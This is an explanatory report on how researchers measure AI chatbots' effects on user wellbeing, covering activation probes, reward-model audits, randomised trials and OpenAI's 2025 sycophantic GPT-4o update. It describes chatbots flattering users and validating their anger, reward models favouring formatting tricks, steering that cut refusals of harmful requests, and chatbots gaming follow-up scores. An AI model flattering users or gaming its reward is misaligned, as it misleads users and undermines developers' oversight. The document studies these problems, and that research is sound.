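The floor is how well a simple reading of the text can predict the answer, and the ceiling is how well the full input could predict it. Some probes do well on this measure. In a study by Marks and Tegmark, probes trained to recognise true statements about the sizes of numbers also recognised correct Spanish–English translations 97 percent of the time. Garg's text classifier scored 49 percent. With that as the floor and 100 percent as the ceiling, $U$ is 0.94. Studies of users' moods would be much easier to interpret if they reported the same comparison.

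### Steering

Even a probe that beats the text classifier may pick up information that the model doesn't use. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model whose middle layers separate true statements from false ones while its later layers produce a wrong answer. A chatbot's activations could likewise contain signs of a user's distress that don't affect its reply.

To test for use, researchers change the activations and watch what the model does. In the simplest version, they add a multiple of the probe's weights:

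$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

In the two-number example, setting $\alpha$ to −0.6 changes the activations to −0.2 and 1.1, and the probe's estimate of sadness drops from 82 to 18 percent. That drop follows arithmetically from the change in activations, so the evidence has to come from the model's reply, which might become more cheerful or might not change at all. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an accurate emotion probe doesn't guarantee that pushing the activations along its direction will change the emotion in the output.

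Any push can disturb a model, so researchers also need to compare the push being tested with random pushes of the same size. They also need a way to judge the result. *Don't Ask* (2026), which tested probes for models' own states rather than their users', had an outside model compare answers steered in opposite directions. The outside model identified the intended direction in 63 to 97 percent of comparisons, depending on the steered model and the state, with a median of 82 percent.

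### What models infer about their users

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied both tests to three open models in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. They used about 27,000 real chats and 31,000 adversarial prompts, which are attempts to get harmful answers. For each chat or prompt, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user and used its answers as the labels. One attribute was the user's perceived emotional state, with the options neutral, stressed, frustrated, angry, sad and excited.

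They then compressed the activations into 128 numbers. A second copy of the model received these numbers and a question about the user, but not the conversation. They adjusted the compression during training until the copy gave the same answers as the original. The table shows how well probes read the compressed numbers, and how often steering with them changed the model's answer about the user to the intended one. Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged equally over the possible answers. Probes trained on random numbers scored 0.32.

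| Model | Probe score (macro-F1) | Answers changed by steering | Answers changed by a random push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 | 78% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.68 | 51% | 27% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.66 | 44% | 15% |

The probe scores are almost identical, but the steering results vary widely. In Llama, probes on the full activations did slightly better (0.70), yet steering with directions taken from those activations changed only 21 percent of answers. So a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how strongly its direction affects the model. The steering that changed 78 percent of Llama's answers about the chosen attribute also changed 37 percent of its answers about the others. All these figures are averages over the 13 attributes, so they don't show how well the method works for emotion.

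Holmov and colleagues tested whether steering changes how a model treats the user, beyond changing its answers to questions about them. They used harmful requests, which Llama refused 98 percent of the time without steering. When they steered it towards seeing the user as well-intentioned, refusals fell to 62 percent. Steering in random directions or on gender lowered refusals only to 87 percent, so about 25 of the 36 points seem to come from the inferred intent. The results include no equivalent experiment on mood, such as whether a model that infers sadness gives different advice.

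The attribute closest to satisfaction in this study was trust in AI, which the model could label as skeptical or trusting. The direction for trust was nearly the same as the directions for good intentions, tolerance of errors and a conversational style, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 (identical directions score 1). A developer who monitored the trust direction as a sign of approval would therefore have trouble telling a dissatisfied user from a malicious one. The overlap may partly reflect the data, since more than half of the texts were adversarial prompts.

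Holmov and colleagues also showed that a probe's performance depends heavily on its training text. Probes trained on prompts that began with an explicit statement, such as "I don't have much money," scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts but only 0.39 to 0.43 on the natural data, where guessing would score about 0.34.

### Emotions in a conversation

Emotional content in text is fairly easy to find in a model's activations. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports directions for emotions that work across languages, though less well on unusual text such as nineteenth-century German drama. It is harder to tell whose emotion such a direction represents.

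*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) examined how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions. The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories, subtracted the average over all emotions and removed patterns that also appeared in neutral text. The resulting directions responded to situations that implied an emotion without naming it, such as a dog's death or an eviction notice.

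In one test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol for pain and asks for more. When the researchers raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" direction became more active, including during the user's own message. The user was just as cheerful, but the dose was now life-threatening. The increased activity is useful for a chatbot responding to an overdose, but it would be a mistake to record the user as terrified.

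The reading also depends on where in the conversation the researcher takes it. Across eight prompts, activity at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly (0.11) with activity just before the assistant's reply. The later reading strongly predicted the emotional tone of the reply (0.87), so it mostly reflects what the assistant is about to express. Claude also had separate directions for the emotions of the current speaker and the other speaker. These were not specific to users and also appeared in dialogues between two invented people.

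Sofroniew and colleagues then looked for a lasting emotional state that a probe could read at any point. They trained a probe on written dialogues, each with an introduction describing a character's emotion. Guessing among the 15 emotions would be right 7 percent of the time. The probe was right 76 percent of the time when the character hid the emotion and 39 percent when the character discussed a neutral topic. But its responses to ordinary documents were weak, and the strongest were to passages with little emotional content. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the training dialogues. Claude may instead infer a person's emotion from earlier parts of a conversation when needed, in which case developers would have no running estimate of the user's mood to monitor.

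Steering showed that the emotion directions affect Claude's behaviour. When the researchers asked it to choose between activities, adding the "blissful" direction to an activity raised its Elo rating by 212 points on average, enough to increase its chance of being chosen over an equally rated activity from 50 to 77 percent. Adding "hostile" lowered the rating by 303 points. These results concern the preferences Claude expresses and don't show that it accurately estimates other people's.

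### The missing comparison with users

No published study appears to have compared a probe's readings of users' mood or satisfaction with users' own reports. The labels have come from role-plays, invented stories and the models' own answers. Holmov and colleagues say their target is the model's representation of the user, which may differ from the actual user. A probe could match that representation perfectly and still be wrong about the user whenever the representation is wrong.

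Some of the data for a better test already exist. Li and colleagues have social media posts labelled by the people who wrote them, and Wang and colleagues have users' own ratings of chatbot replies. A researcher could train a probe on data from some of these people and test it on data from others. The probe would need to beat a simple text classifier and an LLM judge that reads the same text. On the ratings data, it should also predict which replies a given user liked best, not just which users rate generously.

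Even a successful probe would have the same limitation as a judge that reads only the transcript. Garg cites a mathematical result that a model's activations can't contain more information about something than the model's input does, so they can't reveal what a user left out or came to feel only later. Probes might still cost less to run than a judge, or detect inferences that affect a chatbot's replies without appearing in them. Holmov and colleagues cite Zhong and colleagues, who found that leading models change their behaviour depending on who they infer the user is but rarely say so.

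### What reward models score highest and lowest

A reward model's output is already a score, so researchers can audit its preferences without a probe. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2.

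Two reward models from the same developer scored words quite differently. The one built on Gemma put "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, while the one built on Llama favoured "freedom", "opportunity" and "discovery". The Gemma model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of code. Both also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues think this is probably because such words often appear in answers that raters reject as harmful. A chatbot trained on these scores might learn to avoid mentioning the groups.

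The audit also found preferences that have little to do with an answer's merits. Most of the models gave higher scores to more common words. In a search of short phrases, the Gemma model gave "LOVE" 4.6 on its own but 9.0 between pairs of asterisks, which make text bold in many chat programs. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means that about 99 percent of people would prefer the version with asterisks.

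Christian and colleagues compared the reward models' rankings with one from a website where 12,515 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. The models' rankings had an average Kendall's τ of 0.29 with the visitors' ranking and 0.55 with each other. Ignoring ties, a model and the visitors ordered about 65 percent of pairs the same way on average, while two models agreed on about 78 percent. Agreement with the visitors was weaker among the 100 items the visitors ranked lowest (0.08) than among the 100 they ranked highest (0.19), which is a concern if developers rely on reward models to tell bad answers from terrible ones.

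The visitors were volunteers who saw pictures and answered a different question, "Which do you rank higher?" They put the universe first and gravity seventh, which suggests that many were judging importance rather than what they would want. One-word answers are also unlike most chatbot replies. For these reasons, a reward model's low agreement with the visitors is weak evidence that it misjudges which replies people prefer.

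A follow-up study gives clearer evidence that some of these values don't come from the raters. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (such as "success" and "skills") and communion (such as "love" and "friends"). They asked 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing ever and half about the worst. When the question was about the best thing, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, which fits the same difference in values. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

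The researchers found the same pattern in the language models underneath. They compared the probabilities $p$ and $q$ that Gemma and Llama gave to each word as an answer, using the score

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

The logarithms show which model favours the word, and the average probability stops words that neither model would use from dominating the results. "Freedom" scored higher than "love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model.

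They then trained their own reward models on both base models, using the same human comparisons and settings. The gap narrowed during training, but mostly removing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. Since each pair of reward models had learned from the same choices, the remaining differences can't reflect differences in what the raters wanted. Members of an ensemble built on a single base model would share that model's biases, which may be one reason ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately.

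## Randomised experiments on users' wellbeing

People who confide in chatbots may be lonelier than people who don't, but comparing them can't show whether the chatbots caused the loneliness or the loneliness led people to the chatbots. Randomly assigning people to different chatbots solves this problem because the groups start out alike on average, so a later difference too large to be luck comes from the assignment.

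A trial like this can also test satisfaction ratings, by showing whether the chatbot that people rate highest right after a conversation leaves them best off weeks later. This differs from whether the people who give high ratings do better. In the invented example below, half the users are naturally cheerful and half are naturally gloomy, and each user gets one of two chatbots at random.

| | Chatbot A: rating, later wellbeing | Chatbot B: rating, later wellbeing |
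|---|---|---|
| Cheerful users | 4, 8.0 | 5, 7.5 |
| Gloomy users | 2, 5.0 | 3, 4.5 |

Across all these users, ratings and later wellbeing have a correlation of 0.81, because cheerful people rate generously and also fare better. But chatbot B gets higher ratings from both kinds of user and leaves both worse off, so a developer who relied on the correlation would release the wrong chatbot.

Researchers usually report effects in standard deviations. With an effect of 0.2, a random person from the group with higher average wellbeing has about a 56 percent chance of scoring higher than a random person from the other group. Most wellbeing effects in these trials are that size or smaller.

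### Advice that people followed

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. About 95 percent of participants came back two to three weeks later.

By then, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the hobby group. More than 60 percent had followed even advice that an LLM judge rated as high-stakes. (People do pay some attention to quality: *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which badly justified moral advice had little uptake.)

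The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one wellbeing score, in units of roughly one standard deviation. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than those who had chatted about hobbies. At the follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with a 95 percent interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. This rules out all but a tiny average advantage from discussing a problem rather than hobbies. Everyone in the trial had a conversation, so it can't show whether both kinds helped or neither did.

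People who followed the advice improved by 0.11 more than those who ignored it, but in the hobby group the difference was 0.17. People chose whether to follow advice, and those who did may have been readier to change something in their lives. A developer who counted followed advice as a success would have recorded success in three quarters of the conversations about problems, even though the group who discussed problems ended up no better off than the group who discussed hobbies.

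Participants also rated the advice immediately. Their stated intention to follow it strongly predicted whether they did, but their ratings of its value and safety did not improve the prediction. Luettgau and colleagues used these ratings to predict behaviour rather than wellbeing. At the follow-up, they asked whether the advice had made people feel better, which was more informative about wellbeing. The two groups gave similar answers, consistent with the questionnaires.

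At the follow-up, wellbeing was 0.05 higher among users whose chatbot had personal information about them than among those whose chatbot had none, but it was no higher than in the hobby group.

### Sycophantic chatbots

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. It then tested the effects of such affirmation in three experiments with 2,405 participants.

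In one such experiment, reported in a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers told a sycophantic version to treat the user's behaviour as justified and a critical version to treat it as unjustified. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again. The two groups described their versions as objective about equally often.

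Participants therefore gave higher ratings to the chatbot that made people less willing to make amends. Being less willing isn't always bad, since some people have nothing to apologise for. In a companion experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in disputes where online readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The effects were larger there (2.04 points on being right and 1.45 on repair).

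These experiments have two important limitations. The comparison chatbot was told to find fault, so some of the difference may come from criticism rather than flattery. Participants also answered every question in a single sitting, so the results show only what they intended to do, not whether anyone apologised.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) addressed both limitations by adding a neutral chatbot and continuing for three weeks. The researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical support might do harm.

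Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards. But they were less satisfied with their contact with real people (5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). They spent just as much time with others, and the groups did not differ in general mood.

If the amount of contact stayed the same, either the contact got worse or people began to judge it more harshly. Ibrahim and colleagues favour the second explanation. People in the neutral group felt clearly better understood by other people than by the chatbot, but in the sycophantic group this gap almost disappeared. This creates the same problem for validation as when people adapt to a disability, because a change in someone's score can reflect a change in either their life or their standards.

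The evidence on social satisfaction is also weaker than the study's title suggests. Satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, and two of the main outcomes, feeling understood by other people and intellectual humility, did not change. The group without AI did not take the weekly surveys, so the researchers can't tell whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral chatbot raised it.

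In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to call its advice objective. The result of such a test may therefore depend on whether the developer asks people which chatbot they want to keep talking to or which one advised them well.

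### Warmth and voice over four weeks

Friendliness, like sycophancy, can make a chatbot appealing. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers used steering to produce five versions of Llama 3.1 70B. The warmest joked, claimed feelings and tried to build a relationship with the user, while the coldest was formal and distant.

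After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. The first ratings therefore overestimated how much more engaging people would later find the warm versions. Developers could correct part of this error without measuring wellbeing, by asking users again after a month.

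Talking to a warm version of the AI for a month had no detectable effect on wellbeing. The difference in emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, was 0.00 standard deviations (95 percent interval, −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). People's mood improved slightly more after talking to a warm version, but that benefit faded over the month.

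Participants did not rate the warm versions as more helpful, so helpfulness ratings happened to agree with the wellbeing results here. Such ratings are not a reliable safeguard, because people in the three-week sycophancy trial found the flattering chatbot more helpful.

Repeat use would also have been a misleading signal. People given warm versions of the chatbot were sadder when conversations ended and more interested in future AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues classified 23 percent of all participants as wanting the chatbot more over time while liking it less. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one.

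In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial with 981 participants. They assigned each participant to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. The trial measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Neither the assigned mode nor the assigned conversation type had a detectable effect on any of these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use.

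The lack of detectable effects doesn't rule out small ones. With about 327 people using each mode, a simple comparison between two modes has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's initial answers raises that chance. A difference as large as the one in satisfaction with human contact could still easily be missed.

The trial is also useful for validating estimates made from transcripts. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) analysed the 31,857 conversations alongside participants' reports of how they were doing. Most studies that label chats for distress or dependence have no such reports to check the labels against.

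### Adding AI conversations and taking AI away

Trials that compare chatbots with each other can't show whether people would be better off using none. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives, and ate more dinners alone.

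*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that, in the trial of 12,365 participants, those assigned to the conversations found them pleasant. A developer who looked only at those ratings would have concluded that the conversations were good for people.

With so many participants, a trial can detect differences of about 0.05 standard deviations, so a statistically clear effect may still be small. The control group also had no daily task, so some of the harm might come from dwelling on personal matters every day, with or without AI. In the British trials, people who discussed personal problems felt worse at first than those who discussed hobbies, and a month of emotional conversations left people's emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than a month of political ones did. A control group that wrote about personal matters in a diary would help separate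 the effect of the AI from the effect of dwelling on those matters.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead took AI away from users in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. Half had to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers monitored ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

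Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group (p = 0.03). That group also had more in-person contact (0.18) and felt more socially supported (0.10). Some participants described asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Mood and broader wellbeing did not change detectably. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16.

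The main result is only just statistically significant, with a confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19. Dropout was also uneven, with 85.9 percent of the 14-day group completing the final survey but only 74.3 percent of the one-day group. As a rough check, suppose giving up AI had no effect and the people who left the 14-day group were typical of it. Dropout alone could then produce the whole difference if loneliness had fallen by about 0.4 standard deviations more among people who left the one-day group than among those who stayed. That would be a large gap, and Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they reweighted the data to account for dropout, so dropout probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

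Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for 40 dollars a week, which excluded people who depend on it most. The trial compared using AI with not using it, so it did not test whether ratings identify the better of two chatbots.

### Trials that found benefits

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024). According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, people in their experiments felt significantly less lonely after 15 minutes with a friendly, empathetic chatbot, and talking to another person helped about as much. A helpful chatbot without the empathy had a smaller effect, and a deliberately useless one had none. The benefit appeared again when people had 15-minute conversations every day for a week.

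PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness* summarises a trial with 120 severely lonely students. One group followed a detailed plan for using Replika, a companion chatbot. The plan included sharing their feelings and completing psychological assessments, so it may itself have helped. If the two groups were equal in size, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or more. Small trials that find an effect tend to overestimate it.

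Timing may explain some of the disagreement about loneliness. In *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Ruo-Ning Li, Dunigan Folk and colleagues (2026) had 296 new university students either chat with a supportive chatbot, text a fellow student or write a brief journal entry every day for two weeks. UBC News (2026) reports in *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* that students felt less negative after chatting with the bot than after journaling. But only those who texted another student scored as less lonely on a standard questionnaire at the end. The chatbot had expressed more empathy than the human partners, so an LLM judge that scored transcripts for empathy would have wrongly ranked the chatbot above them.

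People can thus feel less lonely after a conversation without becoming less lonely in general. Some users might reasonably value the temporary relief. These results provide little evidence about chatbots designed for therapy, which have their own trials. Luettgau and colleagues say there is no consensus yet about the long-term benefits of those chatbots.

### How immediate reactions compared with later outcomes

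Five of the trials measured both people's immediate reactions and how they were doing after two weeks or more.

| Trial | Immediate reaction | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues: warm or cold chatbot | Warm was more engaging | No difference in emotional or social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues: sycophantic or neutral chatbot | Sycophantic was more helpful and understanding | Less satisfaction with human contact, no difference in mood |
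| Fréget and colleagues: daily AI conversations or none | Conversations were pleasant | More loneliness, lower life satisfaction |
| Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues: chatbot or journal | Less negative mood with the chatbot | No reduction in loneliness from the chatbot |
| Luettgau and colleagues: personal problems or hobbies | Lower wellbeing after discussing problems | No difference in wellbeing |

In these trials, the option with the better immediate reaction never led to better wellbeing later. The last row shows that immediate reactions can also overstate harm, since a conversation that feels worse at the time may not reduce wellbeing later.

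Ratings may still predict wellbeing in other settings. Several of these researchers studied flattery or simulated friendship because they expected immediate appeal and lasting benefit to diverge. Ratings might work much better for choosing between a chatbot that gives correct advice about a tax form and one that doesn't. The experiments may also have missed an effect on wellbeing because the chatbots differed too little or the questionnaires were too general.

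### What random assignment leaves open

Randomisation makes the groups comparable, but people's answers can still be inaccurate. Two weeks after the deactivation trial, the people who had given up AI for longer reported using it 0.43 standard deviations less than the control group. In the ChatGPT records that 326 participants shared, the difference was not statistically significant. People who have just spent two weeks without AI may want to believe that they have changed, or may give the answers they think the researchers want. Either could also bias their answers about loneliness.

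None of the trials assigned people to an AI habit for more than about a month, and some effects may also take longer to appear. In the deactivation trial, the 14-day group had a higher sense of competence and autonomy only at the follow-up, after they had gone back to AI. Effects may also fade, as the appeal of the warm chatbots did. Several of the trials used chatbots that ran on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1. These models are now old, and newer ones may be less flattering or retain more information.

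An average effect near zero can result from opposite effects on different people. If a chatbot harmed one user in ten by 0.5 standard deviations and helped the rest by 0.056, the average effect would be about zero. No trial can directly identify who was harmed, because nobody is in both groups at once, but researchers can check whether more people deteriorate in one group than in another. Luettgau and colleagues did this using clinical thresholds for depression and anxiety, and found that roughly 6 to 8 percent of people got worse whichever conversation they had.

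Randomised experiments can also compare types of user. Giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer, but the size of the reduction did not depend on how many minutes a day they spent on it. The effects of sycophancy were no stronger among people with weak social ties. But most participants came from the general population, so the trials are poor evidence about people in crisis, who may be most at risk.

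### Training on delayed outcomes

If immediate reactions are a poor guide to lasting benefit, developers could train on later outcomes instead. Anderson and colleagues propose this for their opt-in wellbeing mode. Users who agreed would answer questions days or weeks after a conversation, for example about regret or progress towards a goal. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate the chatbot, and would train on them only after validating them.

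The proposal includes three kinds of training signal. The easiest to produce is a score for each reply, based on features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as whether the reply invites the user to consider another person's perspective. The experiments on conflict offer some support for this feature, since the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person's perspective less often and its users were less willing to make amends. However, nobody has shown that mentioning it less often made users less willing.

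The most expensive signal is a comparison of whole conversations by how they turned out. Between these two is a value model, which reads an unfinished conversation and predicts the eventual outcome. Developers can use it to give the chatbot feedback at every step through a technique called potential-based shaping:

$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the conversation up to step $t$, $\Phi$ is the predicted outcome and $r_t$ is the real reward, which is zero until the user answers the survey. After the survey, $\Phi$ is set to zero.

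Suppose a user keeps asking whether someone who ignores their messages is still interested. The value model first predicts a follow-up score of 6. A comforting reply lowers the prediction to 5.5, which gives a reward of −0.5. A question that helps the user notice the pattern raises it to 7, which gives a reward of 1.5. A month later the user's actual score is 6.5, so the final reward is 6.5 − 7 = −0.5. The rewards add up to 0.5, which is the actual score minus the first prediction. Since the chatbot can't change the first prediction, it still gets the highest total by achieving the best actual score.

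That guarantee holds only if the user answers the survey. Otherwise, the chatbot's total of 1.0 comes entirely from the value model's predictions. A developer who trained mostly on conversations without survey answers would be optimising another proxy and could overoptimise it, as with any reward model.

#### Sparse feedback

One objection is that delayed survey answers are too rare and noisy to train on, and too intrusive to collect. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult and call for minimal, private and voluntary surveys. They reply that developers already optimise for engagement and retention, and that doing so may affect people's lives without anyone checking how.

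The shortage is more serious for some uses of the answers than for others. The table shows how many answers a developer would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two versions of a chatbot, if one user in ten replies.

| Difference in standard deviations | Answers needed per version | Users to ask per version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | About 400 | About 4,000 |
| 0.1 | About 1,600 | About 16,000 |
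| 0.05 | About 6,300 | About 63,000 |

A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily run such a comparison before a release, if the people who respond are typical. Training on delayed outcomes is much harder, because the developer has to find out which of the AI's many replies affected the outcome. For now, delayed outcomes are therefore more practical for choosing between finished versions than for training.

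#### Gaming the new measure

There is a realistic danger that a chatbot would raise a follow-up score by lowering users' expectations. In the three-week sycophancy trial, people's satisfaction with their friends and family apparently shifted because their standards changed.

Anderson and colleagues don't address this objection separately, but some of their proposals would help. They want truthfulness, support and the user's agency to be separate training targets, with explicit limits on manipulation, and they want developers to repeat the same wellbeing tests after every major update. Developers could also assign users to versions at random and survey everyone assigned, including those who stop using the product, so that a version's results don't look better because it drove unhappy users away. The survey should include outcomes that weren't used in training, such as loneliness if the chatbot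 was trained on reports of regret.

#### Paternalism

Another objection is that a company should not decide what is good for its users. In the trials, giving up AI reduced loneliness but did not detectably improve mood, so a company would have to choose which outcome matters before judging whether people were better off. A chatbot that challenges its users could also become coercive, particularly if it is optimising a score they did not choose.

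Anderson and colleagues propose letting users choose whether a chatbot acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them or a coach that challenges them. When the chatbot disagreed with the user, it would briefly give its reasons, based on the evidence or the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it or switch modes. Providers would have to disclose what each mode optimises for.

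Letting users choose the mode makes it less paternalistic but limits whom it can help. Most people who tried all three styles in the sycophancy experiments preferred the sycophantic one, and people who like flattery may be the least likely to choose a coach. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore doubt that offering a choice of styles will be enough, and think preventing the harm will depend mainly on changing the models. Changing the models would protect people who never change their settings, but developers would then be deciding how much agreement is good for users.

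## Observation of deployed chatbots

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot agree with people too much. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

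In trials, volunteers use chatbots that researchers have set up. Most of the evidence about chatbots in ordinary use comes from episodes like this one and from chatbot companies' own logs and surveys.

### The update that users liked

OpenAI trains its chatbots on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also brought in fresher data and changed how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

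Changes that are harmless one at a time can be harmful together. In an invented example, the main signal scores a frank reply 1 point higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.4 towards the flattering reply. With one or two of the changes, the frank reply still scores higher, by 0.6 or 0.2. With all three, the flattering reply scores higher by 0.2.

OpenAI tested the combined model, and the automated evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test comparing it with the old version, the small number of users given the new model seemed to like it. Some of the experts who chat with each new model before launch thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. The company weighed a few testers' concerns against the good evaluation and A/B test results, and decided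 to launch.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. It had just trained the model on thumbs-up data, so a version that earned more thumbs-ups by flattering people would have looked like an improvement. In the gold-model experiments, researchers measured the target with a measure that the model wasn't trained to maximise. The nearest equivalent here was the testers' judgement.

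After the update reached all users, OpenAI monitored it for about two days before concluding that something was wrong. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It then began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even if the A/B results look good and the only contrary evidence is a proxy measurement or a tester's impression.

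Another planned change was an optional early-testing phase for users who want to give feedback. I doubt this would reduce flattery much, since volunteers would give the same kind of early reaction that made the A/B test misleading.

OpenAI's account suggests, but does not prove, that training on thumbs-ups makes chatbots sycophantic, though people often cite the episode as proof. The company called its explanation an early assessment, it had changed several things at once, and it gave no results for a version without the thumbs-up signal. It also gave no figures on whether anyone was worse off afterwards. The episode is better evidence about testing, because users' approval counted in favour of releasing a model that the company now says it should have held back.

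### Rating conversations for potential harm

OpenAI's account doesn't give the number of conversations that went wrong. Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million Claude conversations reports such figures for three ways a chatbot might undermine a person's judgement. Claude rated conversations on each, from none to severe.

| What the chatbot might distort | Moderate | Severe | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
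|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | It validates a questionable belief | It confirms a delusion or makes things up | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | It becomes the user's arbiter of right and wrong | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.018% |

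The ratings measure the potential for distortion rather than actual distortion, because a transcript rarely reveals a person's values. Sharma and colleagues compare this to seeing a doctor who both explains the illness and controls the prescriptions. The patient is open to the doctor's influence, but whether that causes harm depends on how the doctor uses that influence.

Severe potential was rare. For beliefs about reality, it appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, about 1,140 of the 1.5 million, and it was rarer still for the other two. The researchers point out that at an assumed 100 million conversations a day, this rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations a day. Signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis, were more common, appearing in about one conversation in 300.

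The overall rate depends heavily on what people use the chatbot for. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1 percent of those about software, which made up around 40 percent of use. If coding use doubled, the overall rate would fall even if the rate for relationship conversations stayed the same.

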